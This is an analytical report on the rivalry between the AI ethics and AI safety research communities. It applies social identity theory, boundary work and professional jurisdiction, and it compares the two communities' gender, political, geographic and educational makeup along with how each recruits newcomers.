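# Social identity, demographics and status competition between the AI ethics and AI safety communities

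## The two communities and why group identity matters

Two research communities study how artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm. The AI ethics community consists of researchers and advocates who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and the harms of systems already in use, such as hiring software that marks down women or the poor treatment of workers who label training data. The AI safety community works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), loss of control over very capable systems, and catastrophes including human extinction. Members of both tend to think that technology companies take too little responsibility for what they build, but relations between the two communities have been poor for years. The dispute is social as well as intellectual, with people arguing over who belongs to which community, who has the standing to speak about responsible AI, and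 whose concerns deserve money and attention.

### Origins and homes

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces the AI ethics community to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, the social study of how science and technology get made. The community's members are reputed to treat a biased system as a symptom of prejudice and inequality in society, and to hold developers responsible for the results. Its main venues are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which both began in 2018.

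The AI safety community has intellectual roots in mid-twentieth-century problems about controlling machines, but most of its present members came to it through online forums, non-profits and AI companies. The rationalist community, a network of writers and readers who try to reason more accurately, has gathered around the web forum LessWrong since 2009 and was discussing superhuman AI when few academics would. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, was an early funder and recruiter of AI safety work.

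Many effective altruists also accept longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority. Bristow and colleagues define it more loosely, as the view that a person alive in the far future counts for as much as a person alive today. If someone accepts this equal weighting, and also believes that a very large number of people could live in the future and that choices made now can affect whether they do, they have a strong reason to put existential risk ahead of most other causes. Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The meaning of "existential" is contested, and Bristow and colleagues note that people in AI ethics also use it for threats to the existence of particular persons or communities.

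Neither community has a membership list, and they publish their work differently, so it is hard to define both by the same criterion. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, set out to build a comparable collection of papers for each. For AI ethics, they took the complete proceedings of the two conferences, FAccT (937 papers) and AIES (833 papers). AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted to it alone, so they started with 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 by searching the output of individual researchers and 35 organisations, including companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind), non-profits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. They left out blog posts, although new safety work often appears first on LessWrong or as a preprint. They therefore classified ethics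 papers by where they appeared but safety papers largely by who wrote them, and a DeepMind researcher who publishes at FAccT could reasonably be counted in both communities.

### The dispute over whether there are two camps

The division became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who also worked on the dangers of AI. They thought the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected harms the industry was already causing.

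Bristow and colleagues call the two-camp picture that came out of such exchanges a false binary. They say opinions do not divide neatly on whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic, or whether openly released models will pose a serious danger. The picture also omits groups such as security professionals, the open source community, regulators, and the "effective accelerationists" who want AI to develop faster. They also observe that people on the political left and right are on both sides of the question of uncontrollable AI. Three years later, NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) took the same position and offered its audience a guide to many factions. AI ethics is also divided internally. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) distinguishes ethics *and* AI, ethics *in* AI and ethics *of* AI, whose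 practitioners ask different questions and have different goals.

Emily Bender, a linguist and a prominent critic of claims about AI's powers, has a different objection. In a July 2023 essay, which the news site OODA Loop reposted, Bender rejects talk of a "schism" as ahistorical, because a schism presupposes an earlier unity and Bender sees none. Bender describes one group as people frightened by fantasies of all-powerful machines and the other as people who study what automation does to others now. Bender therefore thinks the usual picture puts the camps too close together, whereas Bristow and colleagues think it sets them too far apart.

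Neither objection makes group identity irrelevant, because people who share opinions may not share loyalties. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, the social psychologists Tajfel and Turner (1979) count people as a group, for the purposes of studying conflict, when they define themselves as members and others define them as members too. The group does not need an agreed doctrine or regular meetings. Two people with nearly the same views on every question about AI could still see each other as belonging to opposite sides. Tajfel and Turner add that an outside label is not enough by itself, because members must also accept it as part of how they see themselves. But they think that labels everyone else applies can lead to this acceptance in the long run, and Bristow and colleagues fear that the stereotypes may become self-fulfilling in this way.

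### Social identity theory

According to realistic group conflict theory, groups become hostile when they compete for the same scarce thing. Muzafer Sherif studied this at boys' holiday camps, where he put boys who had become friends into competing teams and saw their friendships break down. Tajfel and Turner accepted the theory but thought it incomplete, because people also discriminate between groups when nothing is at stake.

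The evidence came from experiments in which group membership meant almost nothing. Age of the Sage's *minimal group paradigm, experiments, henri tajfel*, a web summary, describes one with 48 schoolboys aged 14 and 15. The experimenters showed them six pairs of unlabelled abstract paintings, each pair with one by Paul Klee and one by Wassily Kandinsky, and asked which they preferred. They then told each boy he was in the "Klee" group or the "Kandinsky" group, but had actually assigned the groups at random. No boy knew who else was in his group. Each then divided money between pairs of other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group, and never gave any to himself.

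The boys divided the points by choosing one box from a row, and each row was designed to set one aim against another. Suppose a row runs from 7 points for a member of one's own group and 1 for a member of the other, through 13 each in the middle, to 19 for one's own and 25 for the other. A boy who wants the most for his own group picks the last box. So does a boy who wants to get as much as possible out of the experimenters, since that box gives 44 points in total and the first gives 8. The only reason to pick the first box is that it puts his group 6 points ahead, even though his group gets 12 fewer points than it would from the last.

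Tajfel, Billig, Bundy and Flament reported in 1971 that the joint total had no significant effect on how the boys divided the money. Their own group's profit did have an effect, but the clearest effect came from the wish to make the difference between the groups as large as possible. Many boys accepted less money for their own group in order to increase its lead over the other. Tajfel and Turner report that fairness also influenced the boys' choices.

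In 1973 Michael Billig and Tajfel told subjects openly that the groups were random, and the subjects still favoured their own group, so a shared taste in painting was not needed to produce the favouritism. It is harder to rule out that subjects were doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner answer that few subjects guessed the hypothesis, and that those few did not always conform to it. They also ask why a hint about groups should produce competition so much more easily than fairness or cooperation to get the most money from the experimenters. Their reply shows that competition between groups is easy to start, but it cannot show how strong the motive is among adults who also have careers, friends and convictions to consider.

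Tajfel and Turner's explanation begins with social identity, the part of a person's self-image that comes from the groups they belong to. People want to think well of themselves, which depends partly on how their groups are regarded, and a group can be judged only by comparison with other groups. They therefore want their own group to do better than another on something both groups value. Money was the only basis for comparison in the laboratory, but in a research field it might be rigour, moral seriousness, foresight or influence with ministers.

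The comparison has to be with a relevant group, and Tajfel and Turner expect rivalry to grow as groups become more alike. Their evidence for this is mixed. In one experiment, Turner had 144 undergraduates discuss an issue in groups of three and then rate their own group's work against another's. When the experimenters had described arts students as definitely superior in verbal intelligence, students favoured their own group more strongly, on some measures, if the rival group came from the same side of the university, arts or science. When the experimenters left the ranking open, students showed no more bias against similar groups than against dissimilar ones, and sometimes less. The open ranking is closer to the situation in AI research, where the standing of the two communities has shifted considerably.

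### Boundary work and jurisdiction

Social identity theory was built on studies of schoolboys and students who, unlike researchers, had no professional stake in the outcome. Philosophers had long looked for the feature that distinguishes science from non-science. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) instead asked how scientists draw this line in practice, given that salaries, grants and public authority depend on which side of it a person falls. He called scientists' efforts to draw this line boundary work. More generally, the term covers efforts by members of any field to mark who and what counts as legitimate in it.

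Where a group draws its boundary depends on which rival it faces. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, campaigning for public support of science, competed for authority with both the Church and the engineers. He presented science as empirical and useful when arguing against the Church, and as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when arguing against the engineers. Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, since both descriptions are true, but Tyndall's interests decided which one he used.

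The closest case to the AI quarrel is phrenology, the doctrine that the bumps on a skull reveal a person's character. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, its champion George Combe claimed to be a scientist, and the city's anatomists said he was not. They accused him of putting a quasi-religious mission ahead of the evidence, proposing theories too vague to refute, and appealing to the public instead of to experts. Combe replied that the experts had already made up their minds, and he told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. The anatomists won. The university refused him its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Physiologists later adopted some of the phrenologists' ideas about the brain without accepting Combe as a scientist. The anatomists were also right about the skull, so calling a dispute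 boundary work does not settle whether the boundary is in the right place.

Gieryn describes three situations in which professions do boundary work: when a profession wants to expand into another's territory, when some of its members want to keep its authority and resources to themselves, and when it wants to escape blame or outside control. The second fits two communities that both claim to do responsible AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh apply the term "boundary work" to disputes over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which venues confer status, and which framings deserve funding.

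In *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), a comparison of the American and English legal professions, the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that earlier studies had focused too much on how professions organise themselves and too little on who controls which tasks. A profession's jurisdiction is its recognised control over a set of tasks. Abbott holds that because professions compete for jurisdiction, no profession's history can be understood on its own. *The system of professions*, a review of the book that followed, describes a survival-of-the-fittest ecology in which professions compete for the right to apply their expertise to solvable problems, and social or technical change can set off new competition.

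AI has created new work, including testing models before release, advising legislators and staffing companies' responsibility teams. Neither community is a profession in Abbott's full sense, with licences and a protected title, so nobody can cite a statute to settle who should do this work. That probably makes the competition for it more diffuse and more public.

### What the theories predict

All three accounts predict the worst conflict between groups that claim the same role. AI ethics researchers should therefore tend to criticize AI safety more harshly than they criticize database design, whose specialists don't claim to speak for the public about the dangers of AI. The accounts differ about timing. If Abbott is right, hostility should rise when new posts, budgets or advisory seats appear, and fall when the parties agree on a division of labour. Social identity theory ties hostility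 more to prestige, and predicts it when a ranking looks both unstable and undeserved, even if no job depends on that ranking. It also predicts that a group losing on one measure will promote another. For example, a community with less money might stress its independence, and one with less academic recognition might stress that its forecasts came true.

Tajfel and Turner also argue that as conflict sharpens, people treat members of the other group as "undifferentiated items in a unified social category". This would lead people in AI ethics to describe all AI safety researchers as longtermists, and people in AI safety to reduce AI ethics to a concern with biased algorithms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give almost the same two caricatures as examples, but attribute them to disengagement, a refusal to deal with the other side's arguments at all. A crude picture of the other community may therefore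 come from ignorance, and is not enough by itself to show rivalry.

People who cross between the two communities are likely to face a penalty, mostly from their own side, and for friendly dealings with the other group as well as for outright defection. Tajfel and Turner observe that the more intense an open conflict between groups becomes, the more disgrace attaches to the words "renegade" and "traitor". Boundary work is another reason to expect a penalty, since someone whom both communities respect makes the line between them harder to draw. If people anticipate the penalty, they will keep quiet, and each may then wrongly believe that nobody else in their community shares their doubts. Bristow and colleagues call this pluralistic ignorance, and urge people to say openly when they agree with the other side.

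### The rival explanation

The two communities may simply disagree about facts and priorities, in which case group identity isn't needed to explain the division. Bristow and colleagues, who don't dismiss social explanations, think one root of the division is how likely people consider AI systems that nobody can control. AI safety researchers generally expect such systems to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while AI ethics researchers generally think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. This difference affects their views on how urgent the problem is, what regulation would be proportionate, and where money should go. Their values also differ. Much AI safety work reflects a broadly utilitarian concern for the greatest number, including future generations, while much AI ethics work gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

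Sincere disagreement can explain even some of the hostility. Someone who thinks the danger of runaway AI is close to zero will find it hard to see why intelligent people keep talking about it, and may conclude that they are serving a company's interests. Indifference to the danger will seem reckless to anyone who thinks it is large. Harsh words about motives are therefore weak evidence of a contest over status.

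Better evidence would come from cases in which the explanations lead to different behaviour. Tajfel and Turner admit that conflicts over real interests and conflicts over status are nearly impossible to separate in most natural settings, but their experiments suggest looking for people who give up something they want in order to stay ahead of the other group. Bristow and colleagues report that the two communities support many of the same policies. If members of one community turned against a policy once the other stood to get credit for it, factual disagreement would not explain the change.

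An experiment could also test the effect of group identity by showing members of both communities the same argument and varying only the author's affiliation. If ratings changed with the affiliation, that would suggest that identity matters, though not conclusively, because readers may have legitimate reasons to trust one group's work less. Using an argument that readers can check from the text alone would reduce this problem. A survey could ask members of each community what they believe and what they think the other community believes. People who merely disagree should be roughly right about their opponents' views, whereas group rivalry should make them overestimate how extreme and uniform those views are.

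AI systems have become far more capable since 2023, giving many people reason to revise their forecasts. This allows a further test of whether disagreement over forecasts explains the hostility between the two communities. If it does, researchers who come to take loss of control more seriously should also warm to those who warned of it earlier. If they change their forecasts but remain hostile, something besides the forecasts is sustaining the hostility.

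The most telling way to find out whether the two communities are divided by beliefs or by group identity may be to compare the criticism two kinds of researcher receive. One changes their opinions but keeps their old colleagues, while the other keeps their opinions but starts writing papers with people from the other community. The first should draw more criticism if the dispute is about beliefs, and the second if it is about group identity. Critics of the second researcher could still have a substantive reason, such as a belief that the collaboration lends respectability to a harmful company, so it also matters what they object to.

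## Who belongs to each community

Differences in gender, race, class or politics could give people in the two communities further reasons to treat each other as outsiders. The existing figures suggest they have a lot in common. Members of both work mostly in North America and Europe, have far more education than the general public, and lean left. The clearest difference is that AI ethics has a larger share of women, although women make up a much larger share of people now applying to enter AI safety than of the alignment researchers who answered a 2024 survey.

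No survey has asked both communities the same questions about gender, race and politics. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) came closest, but it recorded the region, education and sector of its 93 safety and ethics researchers, not their gender, race or politics. The other figures come from separate counts that defined membership differently and often relied on volunteers, so a difference of a few percentage points between two of them means very little.

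### Gender

The most detailed survey of alignment researchers comes from AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research programme. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report answers from about 125 people, nearly all recruited by posting on LessWrong. They promised to give $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible respondent, but the donations they list total $3,720, enough for 93 people, so some of the 125 may not have been eligible. About 18% of respondents helped to lead an alignment organisation, and roughly 60% had been involved in the field for less than two years.

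Berg and colleagues report that 84% of respondents were men and that men outnumbered women by about 9 to 1. These figures are consistent if some respondents gave another gender or none. If the other 16% were all women, the ratio would be about 5 to 1. In a sample of 125, 84% is 105 men, and a ratio of 9 to 1 implies about 12 women, which leaves about 8 people. Women therefore made up roughly 9% of the sample.

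Even with a random sample of this size, the true share of women could be anywhere from about 6% to 16%. This sample was not random, since safety researchers who never visit LessWrong were unlikely to see the invitation. Berg and colleagues also aimed the survey at technical researchers, so they probably missed many people who work on AI governance, which may have lowered the share of women. MATS, a fellowship that trains people for AI safety research, looked at the interests of 719 applicants who had stated their gender. Governance leaned most towards women, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, leaned most towards men.

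MATS also has the best figures on newcomers. In the winter of 2023–24, it had 63 scholars and 20 mentors. The scholars included about four men for every woman and the mentors about twelve, so only one or two mentors were women. Later cohorts have drawn on a more mixed pool. *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, part of an unsigned analysis of admissions by MATS (2026), gives the gender of applicants to four cohorts. Women were 126 of 517 applicants to the seventh cohort (24%) and 430 of 1,373 applicants to the tenth (31%), which ran in summer 2026. Of the 107 applicants to the tenth cohort who met the mentors' standard, 30 were women (28%).

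Across the four cohorts combined, 8.2% of the men and 7.8% of the women met that standard, so the imbalance among successful applicants comes almost entirely from who applies. The main weakness of these figures is missing data. About four in ten of the 2,210 completed applications in the tenth cohort have no usable entry for gender. The figures also describe people who want to enter the field, some of whom won't stay in it.

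Effective altruists are a much larger but less exact sample. The 2024 EA Survey had 2,078 respondents. Of those who gave their gender, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women, and 4.9% were non-binary or preferred to describe themselves. The share of men has hardly changed since 2018. Nobody knows the true make-up of the EA movement, and the survey's organisers suspect that less involved members are less likely to answer.

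The EA Survey is only a proxy for AI safety, because many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare, and many safety researchers don't consider themselves effective altruists. The share of women in the survey was almost three times the share in the AE Studio sample from the same year, so EA figures probably understate how male technical AI safety was.

On the ethics side, the most useful count by gender comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, searched the ACL Anthology, an online archive of NLP research, for 15 keywords and looked up the 50 highest-ranked authors for each. Three keywords (bias, fairness and ethics) represented ethics research, and the other 12, such as machine translation and speech recognition, represented the rest of the field. Tint identified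 gender from the pronouns in authors' profiles and in articles about them, rather than guessing from names. Women were 52 of the 150 authors under the ethics keywords (34.7%) and about 107 of the 600 under the others (17.8%).

If these were random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 9 to 25 points, so chance would be a poor explanation. But the archive's search engine ranks authors higher if their pages use a keyword often and recently, so Tint's lists mostly contain prolific and active researchers. The share of women among these researchers may differ from the share among everyone who works on the topic. In 2017, for example, 24% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional body, were women, a larger share than in Tint's non-ethics lists.

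The keywords are also imperfect. "Bias" has statistical meanings unrelated to fairness. None of the 750 authors appeared under two keywords, which is surprising because many researchers study both bias and fairness. This suggests that each list captures only part of its topic. Individual topics also differ widely from the averages. Women were 40% of the top authors in question answering, the same as for bias and more than for fairness (30%) or ethics (34%), but 8% in speech recognition.

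Tint compared ethics research with other NLP research, not with AI safety, so comparing the two communities requires a common baseline, such as doctoral graduates in AI. AI Index (2021) reported that women had made up, on average, less than 18% of graduates from North American doctoral programmes in AI, with little change in more than a decade.

| Group | Date | People counted | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
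| Alignment researchers (Berg and colleagues) | 2024 | about 125 | about 9% |
| Effective altruists (EA Survey) | 2024 | 1,916 who gave a gender | 26% |
| Applicants to the tenth cohort of MATS | 2026 | 1,373 who gave a gender | 31% |
| Top authors on bias, fairness and ethics (Tint) | 2026 | 150 | 35% |
| Top authors on other NLP topics (Tint) | 2026 | 600 | 18% |
| North American AI doctoral graduates (AI Index) | average to about 2020 | annual survey of programmes | under 18% |

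The alignment researchers were more male than doctoral graduates and the ethics authors were less male, with a gap of about 25 percentage points between the two groups. If MATS applicants represent AI safety instead, the gap shrinks to 3 or 4 points, too small for such rough methods to detect. That comparison favours AI safety, though, because it sets applicants to a training programme against established authors, and newcomers to AI ethics may include a larger share of women than its established authors. We can be fairly confident that technical AI safety was much more male than AI ethics in 2024, but it is unclear how much of that difference remains.

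### Politics

About 55% of the alignment researchers in the AE Studio survey called themselves progressive to some extent. Four people, about 3%, called themselves conservative. Many others wrote in their own descriptions, which Berg and colleagues grouped as "Other".

Of the effective altruists who answered the 2024 EA Survey, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% chose libertarian. Left-wing respondents have become more moderate since 2022. Of the 228 people tracked who described themselves as left that year and gave their politics again in 2024, 61 (27%) had moved to the centre-left. People on the left were about as likely as those in the centre to drop out of the survey, so changes of mind probably explain more of the shift than departures do.

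For AI ethics, the main source is a questionnaire reported in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022). Laufer, Jain and colleagues emailed it to 918 people who had been authors, reviewers or organisers for the FAccT conference between 2018 and 2021, and 60 (6.5%) replied. Of the 54 who described their politics, 67% ticked "liberal" and nobody ticked "conservative" or "libertarian". The rest wrote in their own answers, most commonly "socialist".

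The sample is small, and people with strong feelings about FAccT were probably more likely to answer a questionnaire that asked for criticisms of it. The community is also hard to survey. When Dudy, Simson and Long (2026), in *Taking Stock at FAccT*, invited people to vote on statements about the conference's future, 128 took part, which is 6.5% of the 1,966 members of its general Slack channel. Dudy and colleagues could not tell how representative the participants were. FAccT has also grown considerably since Laufer and colleagues studied it. They counted 224 papers from its first four years combined, while in 2026 it accepted 325 of a record 985 submissions, according to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026).

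The lack of conservatives among the 54 FAccT respondents is only weak evidence of a difference from the AE Studio sample, which was 3% conservative. If the FAccT community had the same share, a random group of 54 would include no conservatives about one time in six. The comparison with effective altruists is more informative. Right-leaning and libertarian respondents together made up almost 12% of the EA Survey, and at that rate a random group of 54 would include neither only about one time in 900. The FAccT respondents weren't a random group, so these odds are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the FAccT community has a smaller share of right-leaning and libertarian people than the EA community.

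The 67% at FAccT and the 70% in EA also measure different things, because many American socialists would reject the label "liberal" but choose "left", which the EA Survey offered. Counting the socialists would raise the FAccT figure. Both communities are clearly on the left of ordinary party politics, but their political minorities seem to differ, with centrists and libertarians more common around AI safety and socialists more common around AI ethics. That difference could matter for questions about corporate power even when their members vote for the same party.

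### Race and country

Data on race are poor for both communities. In the 2024 EA Survey, 75% of respondents identified as White, down from 83.4% in 2018, while 10.3% identified as Asian and 4.9% with two or more racial or ethnic groups. MATS also asks its applicants about race, but many of the groups are too small to support firm conclusions, and much of the data for the ninth cohort is missing.

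AI ethics researchers write about racial discrimination more than almost anyone else in computing. For *Blooming in Muddy Waters* (2023), Tafesse, Young and colleagues spent a year studying the experiences of Black, Indigenous and other attendees of colour at three major AI ethics conferences. Tafesse concludes that these scholars have done much to set the field's research agenda but remain underrepresented at its conferences.

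Laufer and colleagues asked their FAccT respondents whether they belonged to a marginalized or disadvantaged group, and 23 of the 55 who answered (41.8%) said yes. A white woman or a disabled man might say yes, so the figure doesn't measure racial makeup. People who feel marginalized may also have been especially keen to answer a questionnaire about problems with the conference.

The evidence about where ethics researchers work is much better. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 692 papers on AI bias and recorded the country of each first author. The United States accounted for 48.7% of the papers, followed by China with 51 papers, Britain with 47, Germany with 39 and India with 20. The American share was 58.3%, and China's only 1.3%, in general research on fairness, which produces many of the definitions and tests used in areas such as medicine.

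*15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a review of the field's literature, found that most first authors worked in the Global North. It puts the contribution of institutions in the Global South at only about 5% in earlier years but records a marked rise in 2023, so this may be changing.

In Tint's lists, 48% of the top authors on bias, fairness and ethics worked in North America, 39% in Europe and 10% in Asia. For authors on other topics, the shares were 40%, 33% and about 27%. Ethics research in NLP has twice the share of women but well under half the share of researchers based in Asia, so whether it counts as more diverse depends on whether one considers gender or location. The ethics lists included all three of the researchers based in Oceania and one of the two based in Africa. No author in any of the lists worked in South America.

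A frequently cited figure about FAccT describes the people its papers study, not the researchers who write them. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined the conference's papers from 2018 to 2022 and found 128 that used data about people from identifiable countries. In 84% of these papers all the people came from Western countries, and in 63% they all came from the United States. The data often came from old datasets that many papers reuse. A researcher in Nairobi who tests an algorithm on American survey data therefore adds to the Western total. The figure is good evidence about whose lives FAccT research covers, but only indirect evidence about who belongs to the community.

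AI safety has no comparable count of authors by country. The organisations that AE Studio's respondents named, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Carnegie Mellon University, are mostly in North America or Europe. More than nine in ten of the safety and ethics researchers whom Bo and colleagues surveyed were also in those regions. Neither source is precise enough to show which community is more Western.

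### Education, discipline and class

Most people in both communities have university degrees, often advanced ones. *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that 36% of applicants to the ninth MATS cohort were at master's level, 28% were at doctoral level, and only 2% had no college education. Among the 1,652 people who named a university in the 2024 EA Survey, almost 80% had attended one ranked in the world's top 200, and nearly 30% one in the top 25. FAccT is an academic conference, so most of its authors and reviewers probably have at least a first degree.

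The two communities differ more in their academic fields. Three-quarters of Laufer and colleagues' respondents reported expertise in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but 39% reported it in the humanities, social sciences or arts, and some reported both. The 325 papers that FAccT accepted in 2026 were similarly broad. Only 32 were mainly about developing and deploying systems, while 100 were mainly about law and policy, normative foundations, or power and practice. Technical alignment research draws much more heavily on computer science and mathematics. More than 55% of AE Studio's respondents thought that alignment should involve more disciplines.

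AI ethics researchers work at companies as well as universities. Shrestha and colleagues found that Google contributed the most of any institution to the general research on fairness in their collection when they counted every author, but Carnegie Mellon led when they counted only first authors. This suggests that companies often take part in this research while universities more often direct it. AI safety researchers work at universities and non-profits as well as at companies.

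AI safety is a young community. Most of AE Studio's respondents were under 30, and the average age in the 2024 EA Survey was 32, five years higher than in 2014. There is no comparable figure for AI ethics. This is still speculation, but an age difference could affect how the communities see each other, since a professor of law or sociology may not readily accept a 26-year-old with two years in the field as a fellow expert.

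Social class is the largest gap in the evidence. The EA Survey did not ask about income, and the prestige of someone's university is a weak guide to how much money their parents had. Laufer and colleagues' question about disadvantage could cover class but does not separate it from race, gender or disability. Claims that either community comes from a more privileged background are therefore based on impressions.

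### What alignment researchers believe about each other

Berg and colleagues also measured personality and moral values. Alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions such as worry), openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest difference in neuroticism. They valued compassion highly and tradition little, and varied widely in how much they valued liberty. The compassion score conflicts with any view of safety researchers as cold and calculating, although it is self-reported.

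Their survey also compared respondents' own views with what they thought the alignment community believed. Respondents predicted fairly well which lines of research their colleagues found promising, but made large mistakes on broader questions. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board) within five years, but they thought most of their colleagues did. They also thought their colleagues saw alignment research and the development of more capable AI as incompatible, when most did not. And they overestimated by about two and a half times how much the community valued high intelligence over qualities such as a strong work ethic.

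In each of these cases, respondents thought their own community was more extreme than it was. Alignment researchers had no obvious rivalry with their own colleagues but still exaggerated their views, which makes stereotypes about the other community harder to interpret. If a survey found that AI ethics researchers overestimate how many safety researchers expect imminent catastrophe, the error would be evidence of rivalry only if it were larger than the error safety researchers make about their own community.

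## How each community recruits and forms its members

Newcomers usually enter AI safety through organisations the community built for itself, and AI ethics through universities and academic conferences. On either path they make friends, learn a vocabulary and pick up ideas about what good work looks like. After a few years on different paths, two students who started with the same worry about AI may not understand why each other's research matters.

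### The path into AI safety

Members of the AI safety community recruit deliberately. They call this field building, which EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines as work aimed at "growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual community". Shazeda Ahmed, who presented research on the subject at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes the result as an epistemic community, whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues identify four activities that sustain it: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

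They imagine a computer science undergraduate who cares about the ethical consequences of technology. The student joins a campus group that reads books like *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about machines much smarter than people, and starts following forum debates about AI and the future of humanity. Wanting to do as much good as possible, the student takes a job building large language models and reads safety papers from the forums in their spare time. This fictional example can't show how many people take this route. In it, a student with a general interest in ethics ends up in AI safety because that community was the first to offer company, reading and a career.

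Others find the community through books and blogs. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many prominent researchers trace their interest to Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose writings include a very long work of Harry Potter fan fiction. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with strong ties to effective altruism, and it discusses Coefficient Giving's influence on the field. Since the article criticises a network that its funder helps finance, any bias probably makes it too gentle.

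Forecasting gives newcomers a way to get noticed without a degree or a job title. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) calls predictions about future AI capabilities a common feature of safety research, and Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run a tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize. After little participation in the first round, the organisers required every participant to post at least three comments. But *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that participants knew sharing an insight would reduce their expected winnings, and one top-ten forecaster admitted to commenting less for that reason. Other competitions reward persuasion or explanation. The AI Safety Arguments Competition offered $20,000 in prizes, and another contest asked students to write up existing research more clearly.

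The next step is often a training programme such as MATS or ARENA. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that the programme is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. A small group of donors linked to effective altruism pays for much of this training. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups, universities and individual researchers working on the arrival of transformative AI. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried also promised large sums through a fund that collapsed with his exchange.

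The wider field no longer depends on one donor. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a data analysis on LessWrong, found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up or funded institutes. It also found that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. But a newcomer who wants a stipend for a first project is still likely to apply to a programme with EA-linked funding.

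Newcomers can post that project on LessWrong or try for the AI Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer has to win "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that a job in alignment isn't enough. Posting online is faster than publishing at a conference. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in this field. Researchers at companies can also face internal review. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff checked drafts for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

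Jobs, too, often come through acquaintances. The field is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers may work with, live with and date one another. Alex Altair, who vetted applicants for a new research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was much easier than vetting "literally a random person from the internet". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, began inside another alignment organisation and has hired people from AI companies, Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Someone can therefore get advice, training, money, readers and a job without having to convince anyone outside the community.

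### The path into AI ethics

Many people first learn about AI ethics in a university course. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) cites a list of more than 300 courses on the ethics of technology, a subject that mainstream computer science had largely ignored a few years earlier. In 2017, New York University opened the AI Now Institute, and Princeton, MIT and Harvard launched their own programmes.

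A course can also recruit people by making them angry. In *Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026), three graduate students describe an introductory data science assignment that used medical records to model insurance risk. They were told to delete the records of patients whose data lay too far from the norm, and they saw that these patients included people like themselves. A discussion question asked them to think about these patients, but the exercise then continued with the "cleaned" data, and automatic grading left them no way to object.

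In graduate school, all three were working to make AI more capable when they read a paper that traced computer vision research to surveillance. Senior colleagues suggested building more ethical versions of the same technologies, and some warned them against becoming merely the "ethics person". They eventually found like-minded people in a group at Stanford's Graduate School of Education that included sociologists, education researchers and computer scientists. After one of its reading sessions, the three talked together for the first time about feeling like outsiders in AI research, which gave them a sense of belonging. The session had been about a paper in which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that eugenic ideologies lie behind modern AI. The paper is also a well-known criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, whose ideas are common in AI safety.

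Three people's accounts of their own lives can't show how common such experiences are. Many other members of the community were never computer scientists. They trained in law, sociology or philosophy departments and brought those departments' standards with them. Laufer and colleagues classified the papers from FAccT's first four years, placing some in more than one category. They put 61% in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, about 30% in the humanities, social sciences or arts, and 10% in law.

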